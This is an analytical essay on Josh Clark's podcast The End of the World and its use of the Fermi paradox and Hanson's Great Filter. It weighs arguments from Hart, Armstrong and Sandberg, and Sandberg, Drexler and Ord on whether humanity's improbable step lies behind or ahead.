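# Josh Clark on the Fermi paradox and the Great Filter as a frame for existential risk

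## The series and the two ideas it starts from

*The End of the World with Josh Clark* is a ten-part podcast about how humanity might go extinct, released by iHeartMedia in November 2018. Clark, its host, trained in history and anthropology, according to the website Big Think, and is neither a scientist nor a philosopher. Most listeners knew him as a co-host of *Stuff You Should Know*, a general-knowledge podcast that began in 2008. By the autumn of 2018 that show had 1,100 episodes and more than 900 million downloads, according to iHeartMedia's announcement of the new series, *iHeartRadio and HowStuffWorks Announce New iHeartRadio Original Podcast* (2018). In the same announcement, Clark said he was merely interested in the subject when he started, but making the series convinced him that people might soon wipe themselves out.

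The first three episodes, released together on 7 November 2018, cover the Fermi paradox, the Great Filter and existential risks. The rest of the series builds on them. The fourth episode covers natural risks, and the next three cover artificial intelligence, biotechnology and physics experiments, with one episode on each. Two episodes discuss what humanity could do about these risks. One of them, iHeartRadio's *Embracing Catastrophe*, is about the habits of mind and failures of coordination that hinder a response. An epilogue discusses the argument that we may be living in a computer simulation.

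Clark built the opening episodes around interviews. The guests include Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI (search for extraterrestrial intelligence) Institute; Donald Brownlee, an astronomer and astrobiologist; Phoebe Cohen, a palaeontologist; and Robin Hanson, the economist who came up with the Great Filter. Three Oxford philosophers also appear, Toby Ord, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, though Sandberg's background is in computational neuroscience.

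Bostrom matters more to the series than the others do. In an early 2019 interview on StarTalk's *Cosmic Queries*, Clark described the series as "largely based on the work of" Bostrom, who had by then been warning about existential risks for about twenty years. Clark interviewed Bostrom about three times. He was flattered at first, but then decided that Bostrom was using the interviews to reach more people.

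The term "existential risk" comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which applied it to any risk that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Clark mostly uses the term to mean the risk of extinction.

### Fermi's question

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the many chances for intelligent life to arise and spread and the absence of any sign of it. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who never published on the subject but asked a question about it over lunch at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. The story had already begun to turn into legend by 1984, when Eric Jones, who worked at the laboratory, wrote to the three physicists who had eaten with Fermi: Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. Jones printed their replies in *Where Is Everybody?* (1985).

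The replies don't quite agree, but a reasonable picture comes out of them. Konopinski remembered a conversation about flying saucers on the walk to lunch, and a *New Yorker* cartoon in which little green men were making off with New York's missing trash cans. Fermi called this a very reasonable theory, since it explained two phenomena at once. Teller remembered Fermi asking for the probability that within ten years someone would have clear evidence of an object moving faster than light. Teller offered one in a million; Fermi thought ten percent. Later, at the table, with the talk on some other topic, Fermi suddenly asked where everybody was. Everyone laughed, because everyone understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials. The cartoon appeared on 20 May 1950, and on that basis Jones dated the lunch to the summer of 1950. (York had thought 1951 more likely.)

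In York's account, Fermi followed the joke by estimating the chance of an earthlike planet, the chance of life on it, the chance of humans given life, and how long high technology might last. He concluded that visitors should have reached Earth "long ago and many times over". He suggested that perhaps they hadn't because interstellar flight is impossible, nobody ever thinks it worth the effort, or technological civilisations don't last long enough to manage it.

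That last suggestion is very close to the worry at the heart of Clark's series. The only evidence that Fermi made it is York's memory of a lunch more than thirty years earlier, and York warned Jones that he was much hazier about these closing remarks and that Jones should probably discount them.

Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, argues that very little of the paradox belongs to Fermi. Gray found no use of the phrase in print before 1977, and argues that Fermi doubted the feasibility of interstellar travel but never doubted the existence of aliens. Gray seems to be right about the phrase, but the claim about Fermi's opinions is weaker because it relies on the remarks that York wanted Jones to discount. Gray quotes them without York's caveat or the calculation that came before them. If York remembered the calculation correctly, Fermi did conclude that visitors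 ought to have come, which is a good part of the paradox.

### Hart's argument

The astronomer Michael Hart worked out the full version in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975). He starts from an observation he calls "Fact A", that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. Hart argues that if such beings existed elsewhere in the Galaxy, they would eventually have developed space travel and colonised the Galaxy, as humans colonised the Earth. Since they are not here, he concludes that they do not exist.

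Hart knew that in this form the argument was too quick, and most of the paper goes through other ways of explaining Fact A.

Hart argues that aliens could travel between stars. He assumes a ship that moves at a tenth of the speed of light, which would take 88 years to reach Sirius, one of the nearest stars. A crew could spend the trip in suspended animation, or live and die on board and leave the arrival to their descendants. Hart adds that aliens may simply live longer than we do. He also considers the fuel requirement rather modest. If the ship runs on nuclear fusion and turns a third of the energy released into motion, it must set out at about 3.14 times its empty mass to reach cruising speed. Braking at the other end multiplies that figure by 3.14 again, so the ship leaves home carrying about nine times its empty mass in fuel.

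One possible explanation is that aliens haven't had time to reach us. Hart tested this by estimating how long humans would need to cross the Galaxy. Suppose we sent expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, and each colony eventually sent out its own. With no pauses between trips, the frontier would move outward at a tenth of the speed of light and cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. If each colony waited about as long as a voyage takes before launching the next one, the time would roughly double. A generous estimate is therefore two million years. The Galaxy is around ten billion years old, or 5,000 times that. For aliens to be on their way but not yet here, the first species able and willing to travel between the stars must have taken about ten billion years to appear, and ours must have followed less than two million years later. Hart considered that a remarkable coincidence.

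Hart argues that if aliens are absent because they don't want to come, or because they have destroyed themselves, the explanation has to hold for every species at every time. A race of contemplatives near Vega might have had no interest in travel in 600,000 BC, but their descendants a thousand years later might have, or the inhabitants of Sirius and Altair. Similarly, one or two civilisations may well have blown themselves up in a nuclear war, but Hart found it implausible that every one of 10,000 did so. This is a serious objection to any theory that civilisations reliably ruin themselves, and Clark's series needs an answer to it.

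The remaining possibility is that aliens visited and left, but this has the same problem, because it doesn't explain why no others came and stayed.

Hart concluded that ours is probably, for reasons still unknown, the first civilisation in the Galaxy, and that our descendants will probably occupy most of its habitable planets. The original argument from the absence of aliens was therefore optimistic about humanity's future.

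The argument is weaker than Hart made it sound. As Gray points out, it assumes that interstellar travel is feasible, that colonists would fill the Galaxy quickly, that Earth would be among the worlds they took, and that they would still be around millions or billions of years later. Any of these could be false. Gray is also right that it is not strictly a paradox, since an argument that reaches a false conclusion may just have a false premise, and the remaining puzzle is which premise to give up.

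### Hanson's filter

Robin Hanson took the same puzzle and drew a much less comfortable moral from it. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, sets out a path from dead matter to life that spreads visibly through the universe, with nine steps (Hanson says that the list is incomplete):

1. a suitable star system, with organic chemicals
2. something that can copy itself, such as the molecule RNA
3. simple single cells
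4. complex single cells
5. sex
6. life with many cells
7. animals with big brains that use tools
8. humanity's present stage
9. an "explosion" of colonisation

Nothing we can see has completed the path from dead matter to life that spreads visibly through space, and Hanson argues that we would notice if something had. Life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach, and a few willing colonists are enough to fill a new one, even if most others stay home. Colonists would also change the places they settled, and might, for instance, turn asteroids into solar collectors that alter a star's light. Yet astronomers can explain planets, stars and galaxies very well as the result of simple dead processes. At least one step on the path must therefore be extremely improbable, and the Great Filter is Hanson's name for whatever makes the path so unlikely to be completed.

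This puts two groups of experts in conflict. Biologists have plausible accounts of how each past step could have happened without extraordinary luck, and technological optimists have a plausible account of how our descendants could reach the stars within a million years or so. If both groups were right, the sky should be full of visible activity, but we see none, so at least one group is wrong. The optimists may still be right if some step in our past was wildly improbable. If the biologists are right, the improbable step is still to come, which means that the more easily life reached our stage, the worse our prospects are.

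Hanson guessed that most of the filter lies in the biological steps, which he thought we understand least. His rough calculation used a longer list of steps than the one above: about nine hard biological steps, getting the right sort of planet, and not destroying ourselves. If the chance of passing each of these eleven steps averaged one in a hundred, the chance of passing them all would be one in 10²². Hanson put the number of stars in the visible universe at a billion trillion, or 10²¹, so seeing no other civilizations would be unsurprising.

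This is an illustration and not a forecast, and Hanson says that the filter need not fall evenly on the steps. Still, it is striking that one of the more comfortable explanations on offer, with nearly all of the filter in the past, has room in it for a 99 percent chance that humanity fails. (Failure for Hanson doesn't have to mean extinction. A humanity that permanently banned colonisation, and lived on quietly at home, would fail too.)

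### What the silence limits

A little arithmetic shows how the past and future steps trade off. Let N be the number of stars, p the chance that a given star yields a civilisation at our stage, and q the chance that such a civilisation goes on to spread visibly. The expected number of visible civilisations is then

N × p × q.

We see none, so the product can't be much bigger than 1. It could be somewhat bigger, because if civilisations arise independently and the expected number is 3, there is still about a one in twenty chance of seeing none. We can set N to 200 billion, roughly the number of stars in our Galaxy, and try two values of p.

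| Chance p that a star yields a civilisation at our stage | Civilisations expected at our stage | What silence requires of q |
|---|---|---|
| One in a trillion | 0.2 | Nothing much: q can be near 1 |
| One in a million | 200,000 | q must be about 1 in 200,000 or less |

In the top row, humanity is a fluke, so the empty sky is no evidence against its future. In the bottom row, the Galaxy has produced 200,000 civilisations like ours and, as far as anyone can see, none of them spread. In that case, our own chance of spreading is tiny unless we have some reason to think we are special.

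This limit is looser than Hanson's because it counts only our own Galaxy. If p is one in a trillion, his billion trillion stars would produce a billion civilisations at our stage, and q would have to be about one in a billion. This somewhat overstates how small q must be, because light from the most distant civilisations may not have had time to reach us. But a p small enough to explain an empty Galaxy may still be far too large to explain an empty universe.

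We can't infer p from any of this, because the silence limits the product but doesn't show which factor is small. In a later essay, *Where Are They*, Bostrom wrote that the filter may be behind us, in the distant past, or ahead of us, in the coming millennia or even decades.

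## Clark's argument that the filter may lie ahead

Hanson left open where the improbable step falls, and Clark spends his first two episodes arguing that it may fall ahead of us. Put as strongly as possible, the argument goes like this:

1. If other civilisations were out there now, at least one would have spread far enough for us to notice. Any story in which they are alive but out of sight fails if a single civilisation is an exception to it.
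2. So either the others never existed, or they are all dead.
3. If they never existed, something in the history of life on Earth must have been wildly unlikely. There are several candidates, but nobody has shown that any of them was unlikely enough.
4. So the filter may be ahead of us.
5. If it is, we are entering it now, because our power has outgrown our wisdom.

### One exception is enough

Clark considers five ways aliens might exist without our noticing them. Travel between the stars may be too hard, or they may prefer to stay at home. They may be hiding from hostile probes, sleeping until the universe cools, or keeping us in a kind of zoo. Clark usually replies, as Hart did, that a single civilisation behaving differently would defeat the explanation.

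In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) named the mistake that this test detects the "monocultural fallacy". The test is attractive because it requires little knowledge of aliens. If the Galaxy has produced 10,000 civilisations and 99 percent of them never leave home, a hundred still do.

The argument that some civilisations would be exceptions doesn't work against the first explanation, because if physics makes interstellar travel impossible, it does so for every civilisation. Clark therefore needs a direct argument that travel is possible, such as Hart's calculation. Wright and colleagues add that humans have already built craft that are leaving the solar system. At their present speeds, Voyager 2 and the two Pioneer probes would take around 100,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest stars. Their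 power will have failed long before then, but 100,000 years is very short compared with the age of the Galaxy.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, went much further and argued that even travel between galaxies is fairly easy. They imagine a 30-gram machine that can land on an asteroid and build copies of itself. To launch enough of these, a civilisation would mine Mercury and turn the material into solar collectors around the Sun. The collectors would power more mining, which would use up the planet in 31 years. Six hours of the Sun's output would then be enough to send two fusion-powered probes to each of the about 760 million galaxies within reach at 80 percent of the speed of light.

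Running the calculation backwards gives the number of galaxies from which travellers could have reached us by now. It is about 2.6 million if they set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light, and 388 million if they left five billion years ago at 99 percent of the speed of light.

Nobody can build such a machine, and 30 grams is a guess, but the conclusion holds even if the guess is far too low. With a 500-ton machine, based on a design from 1980, the same launch takes 11,400 years of the Sun's output, which is still very little on this scale. Dust is more of a worry. A grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe moving at 99 percent of the speed of light, so Armstrong and Sandberg send 40 to each galaxy to be confident that one arrives. They concede that ten times as much dust would make it hard to get beyond our neighbouring galaxies. Their formula suggests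 that this is true only of the fastest probes. The number required grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so at 99 percent of the speed of light it would rise to several hundred trillion per galaxy. At 80 percent, it would rise from fewer than two to about a thousand at most.

The one-exception test is well suited to the idea that aliens prefer to stay at home. Armstrong and Sandberg list people who would leave anyway: space enthusiasts like the British Interplanetary Society, certain religious groups, utilitarians who want to spread value across the universe, and criminals or the oppressed, who would be running away. A government that wanted to stop them would have to reach the other galaxies first, which is itself a kind of expansion.

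Seth Shostak objected that all this is guesswork about the motives of beings we have never met. Clark replied that resources are scarce, which gives any civilisation a reason to seek more. Shostak's objection is fair against claims about what aliens in general want, but it has less force against Clark, who needs only one civilisation, or one faction within it, to want more room. Clark also needs that civilisation to be free to act, and two of the remaining explanations challenge this.

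The hostile-probe explanation holds that civilisations keep quiet because self-copying machines roam the Galaxy and destroy anyone they find. Armstrong and Sandberg think that easy travel counts against this explanation. Whoever built such machines could put them almost everywhere, so the machines would miss very few young civilisations, yet ours still exists.

### Sleepers and zookeepers

The idea that aliens are asleep is called the aestivation hypothesis, after the summer equivalent of hibernation. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suppose that whatever advanced civilisations value, they will need to process information to get it. Physics sets a minimum cost for this. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least

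E = kT ln 2

of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Half the temperature means half the cost. The background radiation that fills space is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and in roughly 1.4 trillion years the temperature will bottom out at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees. A given amount of energy will then pay for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures. A patient civilisation would claim its territory early, go quiet and wait.

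Sandberg and colleagues anticipated Clark's objection and conceded that "it only takes one unusual civilization" to break an explanation of this kind. They answered that somebody could enforce the silence. A civilisation that plans to sleep for a trillion years has good reason to leave guards to protect its supplies, and the guards might well ban self-copying probes. To anyone inside its territory, every civilisation would seem to have chosen to stay quiet. This is a good reply, and Clark's test doesn't refute it, because there could be plenty of exceptions, all of which the guards had stopped.

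Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) raise a worse problem for aestivation in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, where they argue that a civilisation gains nothing by waiting. The huge gain exists only if a civilisation has to dump the disorder from its computing into the background radiation. But the universe is full of hot objects near cold ones. A civilisation can run an engine between the two, use the work to clear its memory, and push the disorder into the colder object. This uses up order, and one bit of order clears one bit of memory at any temperature. Waiting helps only once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used it up, and until then it has every reason to expand.

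Bennett and colleagues simplify the cosmology a good deal in their model, and they acknowledge that a more realistic one might undermine both sides of the dispute. Their objection is still stronger than Clark's, because it removes the motive for sleeping. Clark couldn't have used it because their comment is dated February 2019, three months after his series came out.

According to the zoo hypothesis, advanced civilisations have agreed to leave us alone and stay hidden. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) classes it among the "solipsist" solutions, which deny that the aliens are really absent. *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis* (2011) makes the same objection as Clark, calling the explanation "soft" because a single civilisation could break the agreement.

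Civilisations might not all be party to the same treaty. The simulations in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016) start civilisations at different times and places in the habitable part of the Galaxy and count the groups that form among those able to influence one another. Most settings produce more than one group. A single club requires a fairly large number of civilisations that last several million years on average, with each arriving no more than a few million years after the one before.

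The zoo hypothesis is harder to dismiss if a single civilisation enforces it. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that one early civilisation could have filled the region with probes that keep everyone else quiet. It could fix their programming permanently with one decision, so no other civilisation would have to agree. Hart complained that nobody had proposed a way to test the zoo hypothesis. A civilisation with that much power could also more easily have prevented us from arising at all. These are reasons to think the idea unlikely, but they don't rule it out, so the first step of Clark's argument is plausible but not certain.

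### Never there, or all dead

Having dealt with the living aliens, Clark offers a fork: the others never existed, or they are all dead.

Another possibility is that expanding civilisations exist but have not reached us yet. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) model "loud" aliens, who expand, visibly change the regions they take over, and prevent anyone like us from appearing there. They estimate that such civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. On this account, our region is empty because a civilisation like ours could only have appeared in an empty one. Hart objected that it would be a remarkable coincidence if aliens had not reached us yet, but his objection applied only to aliens from our own Galaxy. The coincidence is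 much smaller if they have to travel between galaxies.

Clark could accept this and restrict his fork to the Galaxy. The more serious difficulty is that the one-exception test applies to explanations in which civilisations die out as well as those in which they survive. Hart used it against self-destruction, and Wright and colleagues put species that ruin their climate or destroy themselves with nuclear weapons on the same list as species that don't care to travel. With 10,000 civilisations, each would need about a 99.993 percent chance of failing for there to be an even chance that none survived.

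Clark could partly answer Hart's objection that an explanation must hold for every species and for every period of its history. Extinction meets the second requirement because a civilisation only has to destroy itself once, whereas it would have to keep choosing to stay at home for millions of years. But extinction would still have to happen to every species, however different their biology and politics, which suggests that the danger would have to lie in the technology itself.

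Extinction would also have to come early. Armstrong and Sandberg note that a civilisation might launch the probes only a few decades after acquiring dangerous technologies, and extinction would have to happen reliably before then. They conclude that the millions of extra galaxies weaken the extinction explanation, "which is good news for our own outlook". That conclusion is too quick, because they also say, rightly, that the same galaxies weaken the explanation that we are the first. If life had more places to start, the whole path must be harder, but we can't infer which part. Their good news therefore depends on a further judgement about which improbability is easier to believe. There is no obvious limit to how unlikely a chemical accident can be, but it is harder to believe that only one civilisation in a billion survives its own inventions.

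### Looking for a hard step in the past

Clark next searches Earth's history for a hard step, a stage that life is very unlikely to pass on any given planet. The odds of passing it must be tiny, because even a one in a billion chance of intelligence would leave hundreds of intelligent species in our Galaxy, as Armstrong and Sandberg note.

The first candidate is the origin of life. We know of only one case, and we couldn't have found ourselves on a planet where life never began, so we can infer very little from that case about how likely life was to begin.

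Donald Brownlee and the palaeontologist Peter Ward put forward the Rare Earth hypothesis in 2000. They argued that simple life may be common, but that complex life needs a planet with an unusual combination of advantages. Earth's large moon, for instance, helps keep the tilt of its axis steady. But any planet looks unusual if it is described in enough detail, and we don't know which of Earth's peculiarities life needed.

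Clark discusses the Cambrian explosion with Phoebe Cohen. Most of the main groups of animals appear in the fossil record during this period, which began about 540 million years ago, after some three billion years in which life was mostly microscopic. We would expect such a long delay if this step was very improbable, but also if it was easy and had to wait for something else, such as more oxygen.

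The last candidate is intelligence, but Clark's own views count against treating it as a hard step. On StarTalk he called it "patently untrue" that humans are the only intelligent life on Earth. He suggested that if we died out, capybaras might be exploring the galaxy in a million or a hundred million years. Neil deGrasse Tyson, the host, objected that this assumes intelligence helps a species survive, and that cockroaches are doing fine without much of it. If Tyson is right, evolution has no general tendency to produce creatures like us, and intelligence is a better candidate for a hard step than Clark allowed.

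Clark finds all four candidates uncertain, which seems right. But the filter could be several steps rather than one. If the chance of passing each of the four were one in a thousand, and the chances were independent, the chance of passing them all would be one in a trillion. That is enough to make us a fluke in our own Galaxy, even though no single step would look especially remarkable. Failing to find one decisive obstacle in the past is therefore weak evidence that the obstacle is in the future, and supports only the conclusion that the filter may lie ahead.

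### From possible to inevitable

Clark argues that if the filter lies ahead, we are entering it now. He relies on Carl Sagan's point, relayed in the series by Toby Ord, that humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom. On StarTalk he used Sagan's phrase for this, "technological adolescence". Clark could have taken another reason from Armstrong and Sandberg. If a civilisation could begin to spread soon after reaching our stage, whatever stops civilisations at our stage from spreading has little time to act. "Now" may still cover thousands of years, since nobody knows how long it will take us to reach other stars.

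In the second episode, Clark makes this argument conditionally, saying what would follow if the filter were ahead of us. By the third episode, he describes our passage through the filter as inevitable, though he has not established that it is ahead. If it is behind us, we have already passed through it.

Clark did the same thing within a few sentences on StarTalk. He introduced the filter as only a possibility, then explained that we seem to be alone because humans and capybaras alike "will always inevitably destroy themselves probably because of their intelligence". He gave humanity "a very low chance" of reaching technological maturity, meaning the point where dangerous new technologies are fully under control and protect us, though he also said he was deeply hopeful that we would make it. A very low chance is a reasonable inference if the filter is ahead of us, but without that assumption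 the estimate needs some other support.

Read more charitably, Clark may mean that any species that becomes powerful must go through a dangerous period, and that ours has begun. That could be true wherever the filter is, and it is much closer to what Sagan thought. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), Sagan described how civilisations discover science and soon acquire the means to save or take lives on an enormous scale. Some set limits on what they may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. But a danger that some civilisations survive can't explain the silence, because the survivors would be free to spread, so Clark needs a much deadlier version of Sagan's idea.

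### How much is at stake, and how much danger we are in

Two themes run through the series: the future of intelligent life depends on us, and we are in unusual danger. These themes are in tension, because the first is strongest if the filter is behind us and the second requires it to be ahead.

If the filter is behind us, we are a fluke, with no replacement in sight. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that if we are the only ones, the future at stake is far bigger than people commonly think, because our descendants could spread over vast distances in an otherwise empty universe. This makes the case for taking care of humanity about as strong as it can be. But in that case the silence is not evidence that we are in special danger.

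If the filter is ahead, as in the earlier example of a Galaxy that has produced 200,000 civilisations at our stage without any of them spreading, we are in extreme danger. But over ten billion years, such a Galaxy produces a new civilisation every 50,000 years on average, so if we fail, another will appear fairly soon. That one will almost certainly fail too. And if our own chance of spreading is one in 200,000, our extinction loses, on average, only one 200,000th of the future that Armstrong and Sandberg describe. For anyone who gives the two possibilities equal odds, nearly all of the expected loss from our extinction therefore comes from the case where the filter is behind us.

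So Clark can't simply add the greatest stakes to the greatest danger. He can say that, wherever the filter is, we may be the only intelligent life in the Galaxy now. The others never existed if the filter is behind us, and they probably died out before we arrived if it is ahead and they don't last long. If each of the 200,000 survived for 10,000 years, an average of only 0.2 would be alive at any one time, compared with about 20 if each lasted a million years. This argument applies only to our own Galaxy, since both cases leave room for others elsewhere, but it is still a good reason to be careful with humanity.

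## The case that the filter is behind us

In the clips Clark plays, two of his main guests lean against his warning that the filter may be ahead of us. Robin Hanson says the most plausible hard step is the first one, from dead matter to life. Toby Ord thinks it more likely that we are alone.

Ord illustrates how that could be so, even with so many stars, by imagining 100 parts. They can be arranged in 100 factorial (100 × 99 × 98 × … × 1) orders, or about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷. Suppose that only one order works, and that a planet around each of the 10²² or so stars in the visible universe tries a billion orders a second for ten billion years. Together they would try about 3 × 10⁴⁸ orders, and their chance of finding the right one would be less than one in 10¹⁰⁹.

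This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the number of stars settles the matter, but it doesn't estimate how hard it is for life to start, because many orders might work and chemistry might reach one in small steps. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, discuss a similar problem in protein folding. A protein is a long chain that quickly folds into its working shape, although a blind search through the possible shapes would take more than 10²⁰⁰ times the age of the universe. Proteins avoid the search because evolution has produced chains that fold towards the right shape. There was no evolution before life began, and nobody knows whether anything else could have guided chemistry towards life in a similar way.

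### The trouble with best guesses

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* is dated June 2018, five months before the series came out, and two of its three authors are guests on the series. The episodes don't present the paper's calculation, even though it is the most serious challenge to Clark's argument.

The calculation starts from the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake wrote down in the 1960s to estimate the number N of civilisations in our Galaxy that we could detect:

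N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets per star with planets. The next three factors are the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence, and the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the number of years a detectable civilisation lasts. In Quanta Magazine's *Will We Ever Find Alien Civilizations?*, the astronomer David Kipping says that Drake meant the equation to organise a meeting, and that people have abused it by using it as a calculator.

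The usual mistake is to multiply together a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg and colleagues use a toy example to show why this misleads. Suppose the chance that a star produces intelligent life is the product of nine factors, and all we know about each is that it lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars we would expect 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so an empty sky would be a real paradox. But if we repeatedly draw each factor at random from its range and multiply the results, the galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time.

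The average number of civilisations is still 100 in the second calculation, but a minority of very crowded galaxies pulls it up. The median draw gives an expected number of only about nine, and a few low factors are enough to bring that below one.

Sandberg and colleagues applied this to the real equation in two ways. They first picked a value for each factor at random from the published estimates, multiplied the values, and repeated the process. The median result was 100 civilisations, but 30 percent of the results were below one. They then replaced the published guesses with their own ranges for what science currently knows, which gave a median of 0.32 and an average of 27 million.

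Those figures describe what we should have believed before looking at the sky. The next step was to update them on the silence, and the size of the update depends on what we think the silence rules out:

| What we take ourselves to have observed | Chance that we are alone in the Galaxy | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation around 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
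| No civilisation within about 59 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilisation using most of its galaxy's starlight, in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has ever settled our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Strictly, these are the chances that the expected number of civilisations in the relevant region is below one, which is nearly the same thing. The last row depends on Hart's premise that somebody would have settled the Galaxy by now. For anyone who doubts that interstellar travel is feasible, the smaller numbers above it are more appropriate. But even the first row is enough to remove the paradox, since something that had a 52 percent chance of being true isn't surprising.

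### Which factor to blame

Even if we are alone now, the filter could still be ahead of us, because a Galaxy full of dead civilisations would look just as empty. Kipping's argument that we are alone has this limitation. He reasons that Earth-like planets are much alike, so civilisations should arise on nearly all of them or almost none, and the quiet sky rules out the first. In his model, the number of civilisations alive today depends only on the ratio of their birth rate to their death rate. That ratio could be tiny because civilisations rarely arise, which would put the filter behind us, or because they die out quickly, which would put it ahead.

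Sandberg and colleagues argue that the improbable step is in the past. They reason that when a product turns out to be smaller than expected, we should mostly revise the factor we knew least about, which they think is the origin of life. In the calculation behind the last row of the table, the median fraction of habitable planets that develop life falls from 0.64 to 3 × 10⁻³⁸, while the median lifetime of a civilisation stays at about a million years. They conclude that "pessimism for the survival of humanity based on the Fermi paradox is unfounded".

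This result depends on the ranges they chose as well as on the evidence. For the rate at which life starts, they chose a median of once per habitable planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. That choice alone implies about a 40 percent chance that fewer than one planet in a trillion ever develops life. With a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, the chance would be under 1 percent.

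They have decent reasons for using such a wide range. Estimates of how much suitable chemical soup a young planet had could differ by a factor of 10²⁰, and the odds of getting a working molecule by chance fall exponentially with its size. Nobody could defend the exact figure of 50, but they say the conclusion holds unless our uncertainty about the past steps shrinks to less than seven orders of magnitude.

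Their treatment of the future is easier to attack. Their formula for the settlement case uses the rate at which detectable civilisations appear, so it makes no difference how long each one lasts. The only future obstacle left is f_c, the chance of becoming detectable at all, which they assume is at least one in a hundred. That assumption effectively excludes a technology that destroys all but one civilisation in a billion. They concede that radical uncertainty about f_c could change their conclusion. The calculation therefore doesn't refute Clark, but it does mean that he can't infer such a technology from the silence alone and needs some independent reason to think it exists.

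### Why Earth is a poor sample

Life started fairly early on Earth, but our own case doesn't favour either the view that intelligent life is common or the view that it is rare. The reason is an observation selection effect, the bias that arises because observers can only find themselves where observers could evolve. In *Where Are They*, the 2008 essay that Clark draws on, Bostrom points out that anyone who asks how common intelligent life is will be living on a planet where it evolved, whether that happens on a good share of suitable planets or on one in a million billion.

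The physicist Brandon Carter had made the same argument about the origin of life in 1983, and it is still disputed. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) describes an objection by Whitmire, who says that Carter assessed the evidence after the fact. Whitmire argues that we should instead ask how likely life on Earth was before it appeared, and that it was more likely if life starts easily.

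That would be right if somebody had picked Earth in advance and then checked it for life. But we are asking about this planet because we live on it, and in a big enough universe somebody would be asking the same question about their own planet even if life were extraordinarily rare. Bostrom and Carter seem to have the better argument here.

Mars is different because we would be here whether or not anything had ever lived there, so it provides a second sample that isn't biased by our own existence.

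### Microbes and ruins

This is why Bostrom hoped that the Mars probes would find nothing. If life had started twice around one star, it must have started millions of times across the Galaxy, and the filter couldn't be at the origin of life. The more complex the fossils, the more steps in our past they would rule out as the filter. Bostrom thought that finding something like a vertebrate would be the worst news ever printed on a newspaper's front page.

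Clark makes the point with an imagined ruined city on Mars, and takes it that finding other life would mean the filter is ahead. That follows for a city but not for a microbe, as a few numbers make clear. Suppose we start out 60 percent confident that the filter is at the origin of life, 30 percent that it is at some later step in our past, and 10 percent that it is ahead. (The figures are made up, and they treat the filter as a single step, although Bostrom allows that there might be one behind us and another ahead.)

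Finding simple life that arose independently would rule out the first possibility. The other two would keep their ratio of three to one, so they would become 75 percent and 25 percent. The risk of a future filter would be two and a half times what it was, but the filter would still probably be behind us. If the fossils were of animals, and 20 of the original 30 points belonged to steps that come before animals, that would leave 10 points behind us and 10 ahead, or even odds. Only the ruins of a civilisation at our own level would rule out every step in our past as the filter and put nearly all the probability ahead.

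A lifeless Mars would be good news on a smaller scale. If Mars had an even chance of producing detectable life in a universe where life starts easily, finding Mars barren would cut the 10 percent to about 6.

This reasoning assumes that life on Mars began independently. Impacts have thrown rocks from Mars to Earth, and microbes might have travelled in them. If Martian life shared our origin, then life would have started only once as far as we know, and the 60 percent would stand. If the city's builders were very distantly related to us, the city would show that getting from microbes to cities is easier than we thought, but the origin of life could still be a fluke. The find would be alarming anyway, since the builders got as far as we have and then died out.

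### How many hard steps?

Without a second sample, the other place to look is the timing of events on Earth. Carter supplied the model for this too. If the average wait for a step, a, is much longer than the time T for which a planet stays habitable, the chance of passing that step in time is about T/a. For n such steps in a row it is about

Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ).

In the model, a planet that lasts twice as long has 64 times the chance of passing six hard steps. On the rare planets that pass every step, the steps are roughly evenly spaced, each taking about T/(n + 1) on average, however hard it was. The gaps in Earth's history can thus help us count the hard steps, but we can't use them to work out how improbable each one was.

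Hanson and colleagues used this in their 2021 model of loud, or "grabby", aliens. Earth will have been habitable for about 5.4 billion years in total. Complex life has about 1.1 billion of those years left, which suggests four hard steps, but life took perhaps 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests twelve. They chose six as a cautious middle estimate and considered anything from three to twelve plausible.

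If civilisation requires six hard steps, it is odd that we are here so soon. A planet's chance of completing all six would grow as the sixth power of the time available, and about 95 percent of stars will outlast the Sun, some lasting two thousand times as long. Most civilisations should therefore arise in the distant future, unless the planets around long-lived stars are unsuitable. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by arguing that civilisations like ours can only appear before expanding aliens fill the universe.

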